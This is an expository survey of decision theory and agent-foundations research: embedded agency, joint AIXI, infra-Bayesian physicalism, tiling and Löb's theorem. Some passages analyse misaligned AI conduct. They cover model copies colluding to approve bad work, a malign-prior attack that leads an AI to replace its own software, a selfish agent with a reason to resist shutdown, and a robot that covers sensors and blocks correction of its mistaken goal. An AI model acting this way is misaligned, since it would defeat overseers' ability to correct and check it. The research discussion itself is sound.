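In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent starts by expecting to defect while the other cooperates, which would give it 3 per round. Both soon find that they are wrong and try hypotheses with lower payoffs. They cannot both get 2.5, because no outcome gives them more than 4 in total. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, both eventually reach 2, which they can get by cooperating.

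They still have to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, which are hypotheses that the others will cooperate once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves. If each agent has enough of these hypotheses, with passwords of varied lengths, both should eventually finish a password at the same time and find their expectations confirmed. But if one agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand may drop to 1 while the other is still holding out for more. Both will then most likely defect forever.

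The post conjectures that with two players, either the outcome is close to Pareto-efficient or one player gets only its guaranteed minimum. With three players, even the typical outcome can be inefficient. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3 and lower their demands together, so Alice and Bob settle on 2, even though all three would have been better off with (3, 3, 1).

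The method also assumes there are no traps. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, the haggler defects in the first round and can then earn at most 1 per round instead of the 2 it could have had. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy says the ideas could be key to understanding how agents interact, but that the argument is informal and there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

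### People, copies and other AI systems

Nobody has found a natural class of learners with limited computation whose hypotheses include the learners' own strategies. A learner that tests many strategies usually needs more computation than any one of them, so its own strategy is too slow to be among them. A learner might avoid this by sharing work between hypotheses, but no general construction is known. Kosoy and Pathak still described the problem as open in October 2026, despite progress with reflective oracles.

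Deployed AI systems face this problem whenever they learn from people who are also learning about them. Suppose a purchasing assistant orders twice what its user asks for, so the user learns to ask for five boxes when they want ten. If the assistant considers only hypotheses in which requests are honest reports of what the user wants, it becomes confident that the user wants five. If an update then stops the doubling, the user gets half of what they need.

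Tests of a single system can miss such failures. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob would each pass any test against a biased coin, and their weakness appears only when they play each other.

People also do not always want AI systems to cooperate. A developer might use one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If both copies benefit when the work passes, and each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, the reasoning that produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could lead the checker to approve bad work. In the three-player game, Charlie could represent a person whose interests two AI systems ignore when they make a deal. A useful theory would therefore have to predict which agents will cooperate and whom their cooperation will harm.

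## Agents that are part of the physical world

Almost all the theories so far assume that nothing in the world can interfere with how an agent computes its next action. In these theories, an opponent can predict an agent's move or punish the agent, but cannot change its program. Real AI systems run on chips that can overheat or lose power, and that someone can replace.

Researchers call the usual framework Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. The framework puts a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, and only outgoing actions and incoming observations can cross it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. The paper's other character,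 Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input or output channels, is smaller than its world, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it.

### A robot that can overheat its own processor

Suppose a repair robot can reach a leak through a boiler room or by a longer route. When it arrives, it has to choose between two valves 100 times, and it gets a reward of 1 for each right choice. Going through the boiler room saves time worth another 5, but the heat permanently damages the robot's processor, after which the robot chooses valves at random.

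AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action later, so it values the short route at 105 and the long one at 100. It therefore goes through the boiler room and earns about 55.

If AIXI controlled a robot, it could learn that a wheel was damaged, because some program in its prior predicts that the command "turn left" no longer turns the robot. It couldn't learn in this way that its own processor was damaged, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and don't predict them. Even if the damage made it choose randomly for a long time, it would still assume that its next choice would be the best one.

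Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties of embedded agents into four parts, and the robot faces all of them. One part, which they call decision theory, is the problem of comparing actions when the agent's choice is just another fact about the world. If the robot knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the long route, the short route has probability 0, so the robot's expected reward given that it takes the short route is 0 divided by 0. The five-and-ten problem is another example of this difficulty.

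An embedded world-model has to fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. A robot that controls valves needs to think of its processor both as a program that chooses which valves to operate and as a piece of silicon that fails above a certain temperature. How an agent should connect such descriptions is an open problem.

Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor that still serves the original goals. The robot would face this problem if it installed a faster processor with new software whose decisions the old software could not check.

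Subsystem alignment means keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. Suppose the robot searches through many programs for one that keeps it cool. A broad enough search could find a program that has its own goal and keeps the robot cool only as long as doing so serves that goal.

### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

The most direct fix is to have the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies a single Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had studied it in detail.

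Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably assigns high probability to the next reward matching the action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero, while under ordinary AIXI's prior that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

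Normalising Solomonoff's prior removes this failure. The prior allows for programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. For example, it might assign probability 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0. Normalising rescales these to 0.75 and 0.25. With the normalised prior, joint AIXI eventually predicts every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

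The negative result is also limited because it assumes an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI may never produce a sequence that defeats it, but nobody knows whether it learns well when it chooses its own actions. The usual theorems do not apply because joint AIXI is probably harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, its history may therefore fall outside its hypothesis class even if the environment does not.

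Neither theorem covers damaged hardware. Joint AIXI could learn to predict random actions after overheating, but it plans as if it will choose the best action later, so it would still enter the boiler room. An agent that plans using predictions of its own actions, as Self-AIXI does, would value the short route at 55 and avoid it if it already knew what heat does to its processor.

In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a group of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Anything in that world can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embedding, but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer agents with reflective oracles, but these have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such agents would treat self-improvement.

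### Cartesian privilege

The boundary also affects which theories an agent considers simple. AIXI favours short programs that predict its own observations. The laws of physics alone can't predict these, because they describe particles and fields. The program also needs bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe and translate between the physical state and the pixels of its camera. Kosoy calls the resulting bias Cartesian privilege.

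*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) illustrates the bias with a towel thrown over a camera, which turns every pixel black. One hypothesis is that physics continues as before, and another is that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. A program that already computes the pixels needs only a short addition to express this exception. If the addition takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and many similar exceptions are equally short. A physicist would give the second hypothesis far less weight, because a law about particles would need an enormously long exception to single out one camera.

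A Cartesian agent also cannot count its own existence as evidence. People value the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use it to predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. AIXI takes its existence for granted, so it gives a theory no extra weight for explaining that existence.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the length of bridge rules matters, even though a kilobyte of them would add at most about 8,000 bits to the total surprise of Solomonoff's predictor over an infinite future. They say that practical learners may need much more data for each extra bit, as in the password game, and that even a few hundred extra bits could let a hostile hypothesis overtake the true one.

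### Hypotheses that someone else controls

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a Solomonoff prior could be malign, meaning that it could give hostile outsiders control over what an agent believes. Kosoy explained the argument in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*:

1. The true hypothesis about an important AI's observations is long, because it includes bridge rules.
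2. Some possible universe has simple laws and contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours.
3. They simulate the AI and write its observations somewhere easy to describe in their own physics, such as the spins of certain particles.
4. The program "run that universe and read those spins" then predicts the AI's observations correctly and is shorter than the true hypothesis. If it is 100 bits shorter, it has about 10^30 times the weight.
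5. The AI becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation. At a critical moment, the simulators make it expect a disaster unless it replaces its own software with theirs.

The simulators do not have to exist, because AIXI considers every program, and a short program that describes a universe containing them is enough. Kosoy admits that the argument sounds absurd, but finds that it becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it.

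The fourth step depends on a comparison of lengths that nobody has been able to calculate. The simulation hypothesis has to specify the simulators' laws of physics, the place to read, and which of their simulations to read. If they simulate AIs from many possible universes, specifying ours could take about as many bits as our own laws of physics. These bits then appear in both hypotheses, and the simulation is shorter only if

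simulators' laws + place to read + choice of AI within our universe < bridge rules

Suppose the simulators' laws take 400 bits, the place to read takes 50, and choosing one AI among a billion takes 30, so the left side is 480 bits. If the bridge rules take 580 bits, the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, but if they take 380, the true hypothesis is 100 bits shorter. Kosoy and Appel think that bridge rules are probably longer than the laws of physics, which would favour the simulation. The simulators would also choose only among AIs worth controlling, whereas the bridge rules have to pick out the AI from all other objects, including clumps of dust.

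More evidence may not help the AI in time. The simulators can predict everything correctly until the critical moment, so the two hypotheses keep their relative weights. A false prediction at that moment refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the AI may already have replaced its software. The simulators could also threaten a disaster if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. The AI would then never depart from it or discover that the threat was empty.

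One defence is to take an action only when it is safe under every plausible hypothesis, as in delegative reinforcement learning. But if the true hypothesis has 10^30 times less weight than the leading one, the agent would have to check every hypothesis down to that weight, and an action would rarely be safe under all of them. Telling the AI to ignore simulations is also difficult, because AIXI's hypotheses are programs and nothing marks any of them as a simulation.

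The argument is weakest for learners with limited computation, which cannot run a universe full of intelligent beings. They cannot run the exact laws of our universe either, so they would have to compare approximations of both. An advanced AI might still reason about what such simulators would want, and Kosoy and Appel say the attack requires the AI to predict this in some detail. The argument therefore reveals a flaw in Solomonoff's prior but does not show that any practical learner shares it.

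### Hypotheses about physics and computations

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism removes bridge rules from the hypotheses. A physicalist hypothesis describes the world without reference to the agent's inputs. It is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, and it can include links between the two, such as a calculator's display showing the output of program P. Mathematically, each hypothesis is a slightly generalised credal set.

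A calculation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the world runs. It counts a program as running if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose the display shows 1 with probability 0.8 if P outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if P outputs 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.4, so the world runs P with probability at least 0.6. If the display were perfectly reliable, the probability would be 1. If the display looked the same whatever P's output was, it would provide no evidence that the world runs P.

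The agent uses the same method to find itself. It knows its own source code and considers what that code would do if given a view of a red room as input. If the world would differ depending on whether the code responded by raising the left hand or the right, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

This addresses each of the earlier problems. A hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes black would now need roughly as many extra bits as the agent's whole program. A hypothesis has more influence on the agent's choices if it makes the agent's existence likely, so explaining that existence through evolution counts in the hypothesis's favour. Hostile simulators remain possible, but they no longer gain an overwhelming advantage from simpler bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel hope this will make the defence based on agreement between hypotheses practical.

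The robot could also represent its own destruction as a world that stops running its program. Random errors are harder to handle. If someone could run the agent's program with false memories, the agent could not trust its memory and so could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat an action as under the agent's control only if the world really ran the agent's program at every earlier step it remembers and its computer gave correct answers. A damaged processor may not meet these conditions.

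A physicalist agent's utility function depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. For example, an agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond". It then prefers worlds that run this physics with many diamonds in it. The agent values a detailed simulation of a diamond as much as a real one. It also gains nothing from a second copy of the same computation, since there is no clear way to count copies. For instance, a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors could be counted as running one program or two.

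### The monotonicity principle

In the 2021 theory, an agent can be certain that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations, perhaps on a scale smaller than any known particle. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it can't usefully prefer that a program not run. Under this constraint, called the monotonicity principle, running more programs never lowers the agent's utility.

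Human values don't work this way. Suppose a computer runs two programs, a happy person whose life is worth 1 and a person in agony whose life is worth −10. The agent can leave the computer on or switch it off, which stops both programs.

| | Most people's judgement | 2021 theory, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Switch it off | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The agent leaves the computer on. It can't rule out that the person in agony is being simulated somewhere else, so switching the computer off would lose only the happy person.

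For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. In Kosoy and Appel's version of selfish utility, only the best-off copy of the agent counts. An agent with a life worth 9 would therefore agree to become ten different copies, one with a life worth 10 and nine with lives worth 0.

Kosoy and Appel considered several explanations. People may not be perfect physicalists, the theory may be wrong, or an agent may never be certain that death is final. They also considered accepting the consequences. They argued that an AI with this flaw might still do nearly what its user wanted, since it would rarely have to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse. But they described an AI that serves two users, Alice and Bob, by creating a separate world for each. If Alice's world contains things that Bob would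 consider atrocities, the AI might greatly underestimate how bad this compromise is.

### Removing monotonicity

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presents a new bridge transform and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The old transform keeps every possibility consistent with the hypothesis, including those where the world runs extra programs. The new one starts from the possibilities in which physics reveals as little as possible about programs' outputs. A hypothesis can therefore imply that a program is not running. If the agent knows that the person in agony runs only on this computer, it now values switching the computer off at 0 instead of −10, so it switches the computer off.

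Under the old transform, learning more never adds possibilities that the agent had excluded. The new transform lacks this useful property. Ogren gives a counterexample with a world that has only one possible physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the output, it concludes that the world is not running the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the world is running it, although nothing physical has changed.

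In the case of the person in agony, an agent that knew nothing about how a data centre's physical state depends on its programs would be confident that nobody was suffering there. The 2021 theory has the opposite problem, because its agent can never be confident that nobody is suffering.

Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021, called it an easy way to avoid monotonicity, and expected it to make learning harder in some way. Ogren regards monotonicity as resolved and sees the missing connection to learning theory as the largest remaining gap. Until someone proves regret bounds for the new version, it is unclear how much the lost property matters.

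### Would physicalist agents agree?

No version of the theory yet has a practical algorithm with a performance guarantee. Kosoy told Filan that simple guarantees should be provable when the agent can run an experiment, at little loss, that reveals which universe it is in, but the 2021 paper proved none. The paper also left open how to define a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses. AIXI has no obvious physicalist version, because a physicalist agent has to refer to its own source code and an uncomputable agent has no finite source code.

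*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) makes some progress in using the theory to interpret quantum mechanics, but still describes the framework as somewhat tentative. In the version Kosoy outlined to Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual probabilities, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how these values are correlated.

The most important open question about hostile hypotheses is whether physicalist agents that share their evidence must agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must agree on a probability if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Cartesian agents do not have the same prior in this sense, because each one's prior is about its own inputs. An AI might therefore conclude that it is in a simulation, while its user, who has the same evidence, has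 no reason to think so. Kosoy conjectures that a version of Aumann's theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe, which would rule out such disagreements.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and two agents that agreed could both be wrong. Kosoy and Appel also suspect that people are not perfect physicalists, so a theorem about two physicalist agents might not apply to an AI and its user.

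A Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism on its own. AIXI cannot, because it has no finite source code to look for in the world, but a metacognitive agent could run a short version of its own program and look for that. This might make hostile hypotheses less dangerous even if the developers never built physicalism in. Kosoy told Filan that developers would still need the theory to predict such an agent, because it could end up with a very different hypothesis from the one they expected.

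## Reflective stability: trusting successors and keeping goals

An embedded agent can change its own program. It might install new software, train a replacement, or rewrite the code that determines its future actions. A developer who has proved that an agent is safe today also needs to know whether the agent would keep the features that the proof relies on.

A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when able to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define this through an agent's trust in its later self. The agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify it. A set of features tiles if the agent trusts its later versions, so that the features repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

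An agent's goals can be stable even if its way of learning or deciding is not. In the coin game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, an agent that updated each environment separately would want to replace its update rule before the coin landed, while keeping its goal. But people who argue that an agent will keep its goals usually assume that it will keep making decisions the same way, so Demski and colleagues study whole designs rather than single features.

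### Why an agent usually keeps its goals

Suppose a repair robot values only the number of leaks it fixes. If it keeps this goal, it will fix 100 leaks next month. If it replaces the goal with polishing valves, it will polish 500 valves and fix 2 leaks. The robot judges both options by its current goal, which gives no value to polished valves, so it compares 100 leaks with 2 and keeps the goal.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents will generally protect their goals for this reason. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of the claim for agents that modify themselves only if they expect the change to strictly increase utility, as measured by their present utility function. Such an agent never changes its utility function or the way it discounts later rewards.

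The argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and co-authors, compares three ways to do this. Suppose the robot can install a utility function that scores every outcome as 1,000. If it did, it would have no reason to do anything, including fix leaks.

| How the robot scores the future | Keep the goal | Install the new one | Choice |
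|---|---|---|---|
| With the utility function it will have by then | 100 | 1,000 | Installs it |
| With its present utility function, ignoring that its behaviour would change | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| With its present utility function, predicting how its behaviour would change | 100 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The second robot could lose its goal by accident, or in return for a slightly longer battery life. AIXI makes a related mistake in the boiler room, where it assumes that it will always choose the best action later. Everitt and co-authors conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents of the third kind. They also study agents that rewrite their policy directly and leave their utility function alone. These agents cannot make the first robot's mistake, because they never use a new utility function to score the results.

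Even the third robot would give up its goal if doing so got enough leaks fixed. Suppose someone who could read its code offered to fix 300 leaks if it switched to polishing valves. The robot would compare 302 fixed leaks with 100 and accept. Theorems about stability exclude such cases with a fairness assumption, namely that the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on how it thinks.

Goals that shift with time are unstable too. Suppose the robot divides the value of a job by one plus the number of days until it happens. It can do a quick repair worth 10 on day 10 or an overhaul worth 15 on day 12. Today the repair is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the overhaul 15/13, or about 1.15, so the robot plans the overhaul. On day 10 the repair is worth 10 and the overhaul 5, so it does the repair instead. The robot would therefore like to rewrite itself today so that it sticks to the overhaul.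 If it instead took 10% off the value for each day of delay, it would prefer the overhaul on both dates. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only discounting by a constant percentage avoids such reversals.

### Rewriting oneself before meeting a predictor

An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it learns on Monday that Omega will read its program on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. If it leaves its program alone, Omega will predict that it takes both boxes, and the agent will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, Omega will put $1 million inside. On Monday the rewrite still affects what Omega does, so causal decision theory recommends it.

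The rewrite fixes only part of the problem. If Omega had already read the program on Sunday for a second game, nothing the agent did on Monday could change that prediction. The agent would therefore rewrite itself to take one box in the first game and both boxes in the second.

Evidential decision theory avoids this, since taking one box is evidence that the box is full. But it fails in counterfactual mugging, because the agent refuses to pay once it has seen heads. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski treats tiling as a test of agent designs and notes that most existing decision theories fail it.

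Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, is meant to pass the test. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. It calculates expected utility with its original prior, so it pays in counterfactual mugging. It has less need to bind itself in advance, because it already acts as if it had made the commitment.

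Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response for one situation at a time, which can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a green or red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Each time, the agent knows whether it is making the first or the second choice. If it thinks it presses red on the other occasion with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q. Red looks better whenever q is above two thirds, so the agent can end up with $5 instead of $10.

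UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green both times. However, even 40 situations with two possible actions each give about 1.1 trillion policies to compare.

### The Löbian obstacle

The early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, and they ran into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle. It arises as follows:

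1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, called T.
2. The agent wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T.
3. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict them. If it could, it would hardly need a faster successor.
4. It does know that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
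5. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove, within T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem makes the last step impossible. The theorem is that T proves x whenever it proves "if T proves x, then x". So if T could prove "if T proves that burning down the building is safe, then it is safe", it would also prove that burning down the building is safe. An agent that could prove this kind of statement for every action could prove every action safe, which would make its proofs worthless.

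The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, "if T proves L, then x". If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and from these two facts it could derive x. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves x". Combined with the assumption "if T proves x, then x", this gives "if T proves L, then x", which is L. T has therefore proved L, so it can also prove x.

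The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let level 0 be T, and let each higher level add the axiom that everything the level below proves is true. An agent at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98, and so on. If the agent replaces itself once a day, it reaches level 0 after 100 days and can approve no further successor of this kind, and starting at a higher level only postpones this.

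Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories in which each one can prove the next trustworthy. This sequence creates a new problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a robot has to press a button at some point. It can prove that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, so it leaves the job to the successor, which does the same. Every robot has a proof that the goal will be met, but none of them presses the button.

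In Benja Fallenstein's approach, the agent proves only that nothing will go wrong for the next k steps, where k is an unspecified whole number. The axioms let the agent convert a successor's proof about k steps into a conclusion about k − 1 steps. One safe step of its own and k − 1 safe steps by the successor make k, so the agent can approve a successor that reasons the same way. This works for goals such as "no fire within k steps", but not for "press the button eventually". The 2013 paper also extended its methods to uncertain environments, but only crudely.

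### Proving that a proof will exist

In May 2025 James Payor returned to the problem in a much smaller setting, in *Working through a small tiling result*. A program is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it sees, as its successor. It should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every chain of accepted successors must keep accepting chocolate.

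The obvious program accepts a successor if it can prove that every chain starting from that successor accepts chocolate. But it cannot accept a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that its own proofs are always right, including any proof that a chocolate-refusing program is good.

Payor solves this by changing the definition of a good program. A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The new program accepts only successors that it can prove good.

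The new program accepts its own copy because the copy passes both checks. The copy accepts chocolate by construction, and it accepts a successor only after finding a proof that the successor is good, so such a proof exists for every successor it accepts. The new program also accepts Payor's first program and every successor that program would have accepted.

In return, the program proves less. It can prove that each later generation will have a proof, but not that what those proofs say is true. A person who trusts T can draw that conclusion from outside and be sure that the chain keeps accepting chocolate. Payor notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier, and calls the method brittle. If a successor looks instead for a proof that a proof exists, which seems a harmless change, the program rejects it, because T cannot show in general that finding such a proof guarantees that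 the original proof exists.

One reader suggested accepting a small risk of failure in each generation. If the first successor has a 1% chance of failing and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many generations follow. With a constant risk of 0.1%, there is only a 37% chance that all of the first 1,000 generations succeed. Payor replied that the agent would also need a reason to trust the probabilities, and that logical induction is the best known approach to this but still leaves gaps.

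### Payor's lemma

A result that Payor had found earlier shows that self-reference can also help. Writing □x for "T proves x", the two theorems are:

Löb's theorem: if T proves □x → x, then T proves x

Payor's lemma: if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x

Andrew Critch published the lemma in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* and used it to show how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate. Let x be the statement that both programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x would imply x, written □(□x → x). This rule satisfies the lemma's condition, so T proves that both cooperate.

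The proof of the lemma takes a few lines:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true, because an "if" statement with a true second part is true.
2. T can prove step 1, so a proof of x can be turned into a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x. Combining this with step 2 gives □x → x.
4. T has now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true, and by the assumption so is x.

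This proof does not need the sentence L. It also relies less on the rule that an agent that accepts both x and "x implies y" must also accept y. That rule fails for uncertain beliefs. If accepting a statement means giving it a probability of at least 90%, an agent can accept both premises and still give y a probability of only 80%. The proof of Payor's lemma uses the rule only when the implication is certain, and in that case the rule still holds.

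This is one reason to expect the lemma to carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem implies, in effect, that an agent can trust its proofs about x only if it has already proved x. Forecasters, by contrast, can trust their forecasts and still think rain unlikely. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can also fail if one program uses slightly stronger axioms than the other, even if each would consider the other's axioms almost certainly correct. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski conjectures that some version of the lemma holds for many theories of self-referential probability, but calls the supporting theorem very limited evidence.

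### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched three tiling results for probabilistic agents that use UDT.

According to the first, under the fairness assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites itself, because any such policy has the same effects as some policy that behaves that way from the start. But this agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

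The second result covers UDT 1.0 and assumes that problems like the two buttons never arise. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with it because the agent's trust follows almost directly from this assumption.

In the third result, the agent knows that it will use the UDT 1.0 rule later, but not what it will do. Suppose at noon the robot expects route A to be worth 8 tonight and route B to be worth 6. It could solder a circuit that forces it to take route A. The circuit gains it nothing if it expects its own choice tonight to be worth 8, but if it doubts its judgement and expects that choice to be worth only 7, it will solder the circuit.

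The theorem excludes this doubt by assuming that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best option, even before it knows which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also allows only rewrites that fix a single response in a single situation and cannot trigger further rewrites.

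### What a theorem about learning agents would have to show

A learning agent starts out with poor estimates of its own future choices, so a realistic theorem would have to show that its self-trust improves with experience. An undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, attempts this. It first shows that the 2025 proof does not amplify errors, so if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most 0.1, for example, no rewrite looks more than 0.1 better than leaving itself alone. It then gives conditions under which a learner's expected gain from rewriting itself, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

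A guarantee that the average expected gain from rewriting shrinks over time is weak if a single rewrite is permanent. Suppose the expected gain in round t is 1/√t. The average over 10,000 rounds is only about 0.02, but the gain in the first round is 1, so the agent has a strong reason to rewrite itself then. The draft keeps this from being disastrous by retaining the restriction to one response at a time. Demski and colleagues expect any realistic theorem to need some limit of this kind, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

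The draft also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the agent acts well in the evening and 0.2 if it acts badly, while B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 either way. But if choosing A is a sign that the agent will act badly in the evening, and choosing B is a sign that it will act well, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. The assumption excludes such cases, although an agent that uses one rule everywhere should expect its choices to be related. The draft can drop the assumption if the agent settles for a weaker kind of optimality or explores regularly, but exploration is dangerous when there are traps.

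A UDT agent judges everything by its original prior, which creates a further difficulty for learners. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and an agent should not stay committed to plans based on them. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a version of counterfactual mugging. The agent is asked to pay $10 after heads, and after tails it receives $100 if it would have paid after heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice flips.

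If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if its estimate is below 10/11. It pays after 12 heads in 18 flips, when its estimate is 13/20, but refuses after 18 heads, when its estimate is 19/20. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. A good theory would have the agent treat the results of its own computations the same way, learning from them unless it has a reason not to. This requires a definition of what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues take one from unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, who modified logical induction so that its changes of belief can be treated as Bayesian updates. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a few further conditions on the agent's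 beliefs would then be enough for a tiling theorem.

### When later selves do not trust each other

An agent can work against itself even if its goal never changes. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, March 2026) describes an agent as a series of players, one for each moment, who share a reward function. The agent is locally rational if each player does the best it can, given what it expects later players to do.

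Suppose the agent has three options every day, worth 3, 2 and 0, and each day of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Each day's player chooses the option worth 2 if all earlier players did, and otherwise chooses 0. Continuing this pattern is worth 2/0.1 = 20, while switching to the option worth 3 yields only 3, because every later player would then choose 0. Each player therefore predicts the others correctly and does the best it can given their choices, but the total would be 30 if they all chose 3.

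A player that could rewrite all its successors at once would do so and gain 10. Rewriting only tomorrow's player to choose 3 would make things worse, because every player after that would choose 0. This agent therefore passes a test that allows only single changes, even though its behaviour is clearly bad. Demski and colleagues' second theorem does not cover this agent, because the theorem assumes there are no coordination problems of this kind.

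The threat that sustains the pattern is also doubtful. If one player took the 3, the next would expect 0 from its successors whatever it did, so it could gain 3 by ignoring the threat. Standard game theory rules out all such threats, which Vazquez Nuñez considers too strict because people do sometimes punish others even when they lose by it.

Vazquez Nuñez conjectures that agents with consistent behaviour share an identity, a simple picture of themselves that each player respects and expects the others to respect. For example, a recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who they are, without calculating how one drink would affect their later choices. The conjecture has no formal statement yet, and the model leaves out what the players believe about each other's beliefs.

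### Stability protects bad goals too

The argument for keeping a goal applies to any goal, including one given by mistake. Suppose developers want the repair robot to fix leaks but accidentally give it the goal of making sensors read "dry". It learns to cover the sensors, and 100 of them read "dry". If the developers corrected the goal, the robot would uncover the sensors and only 60 would read "dry". The robot has a reason to prevent the correction because 100 "dry" readings are better than 60 by its present goal.

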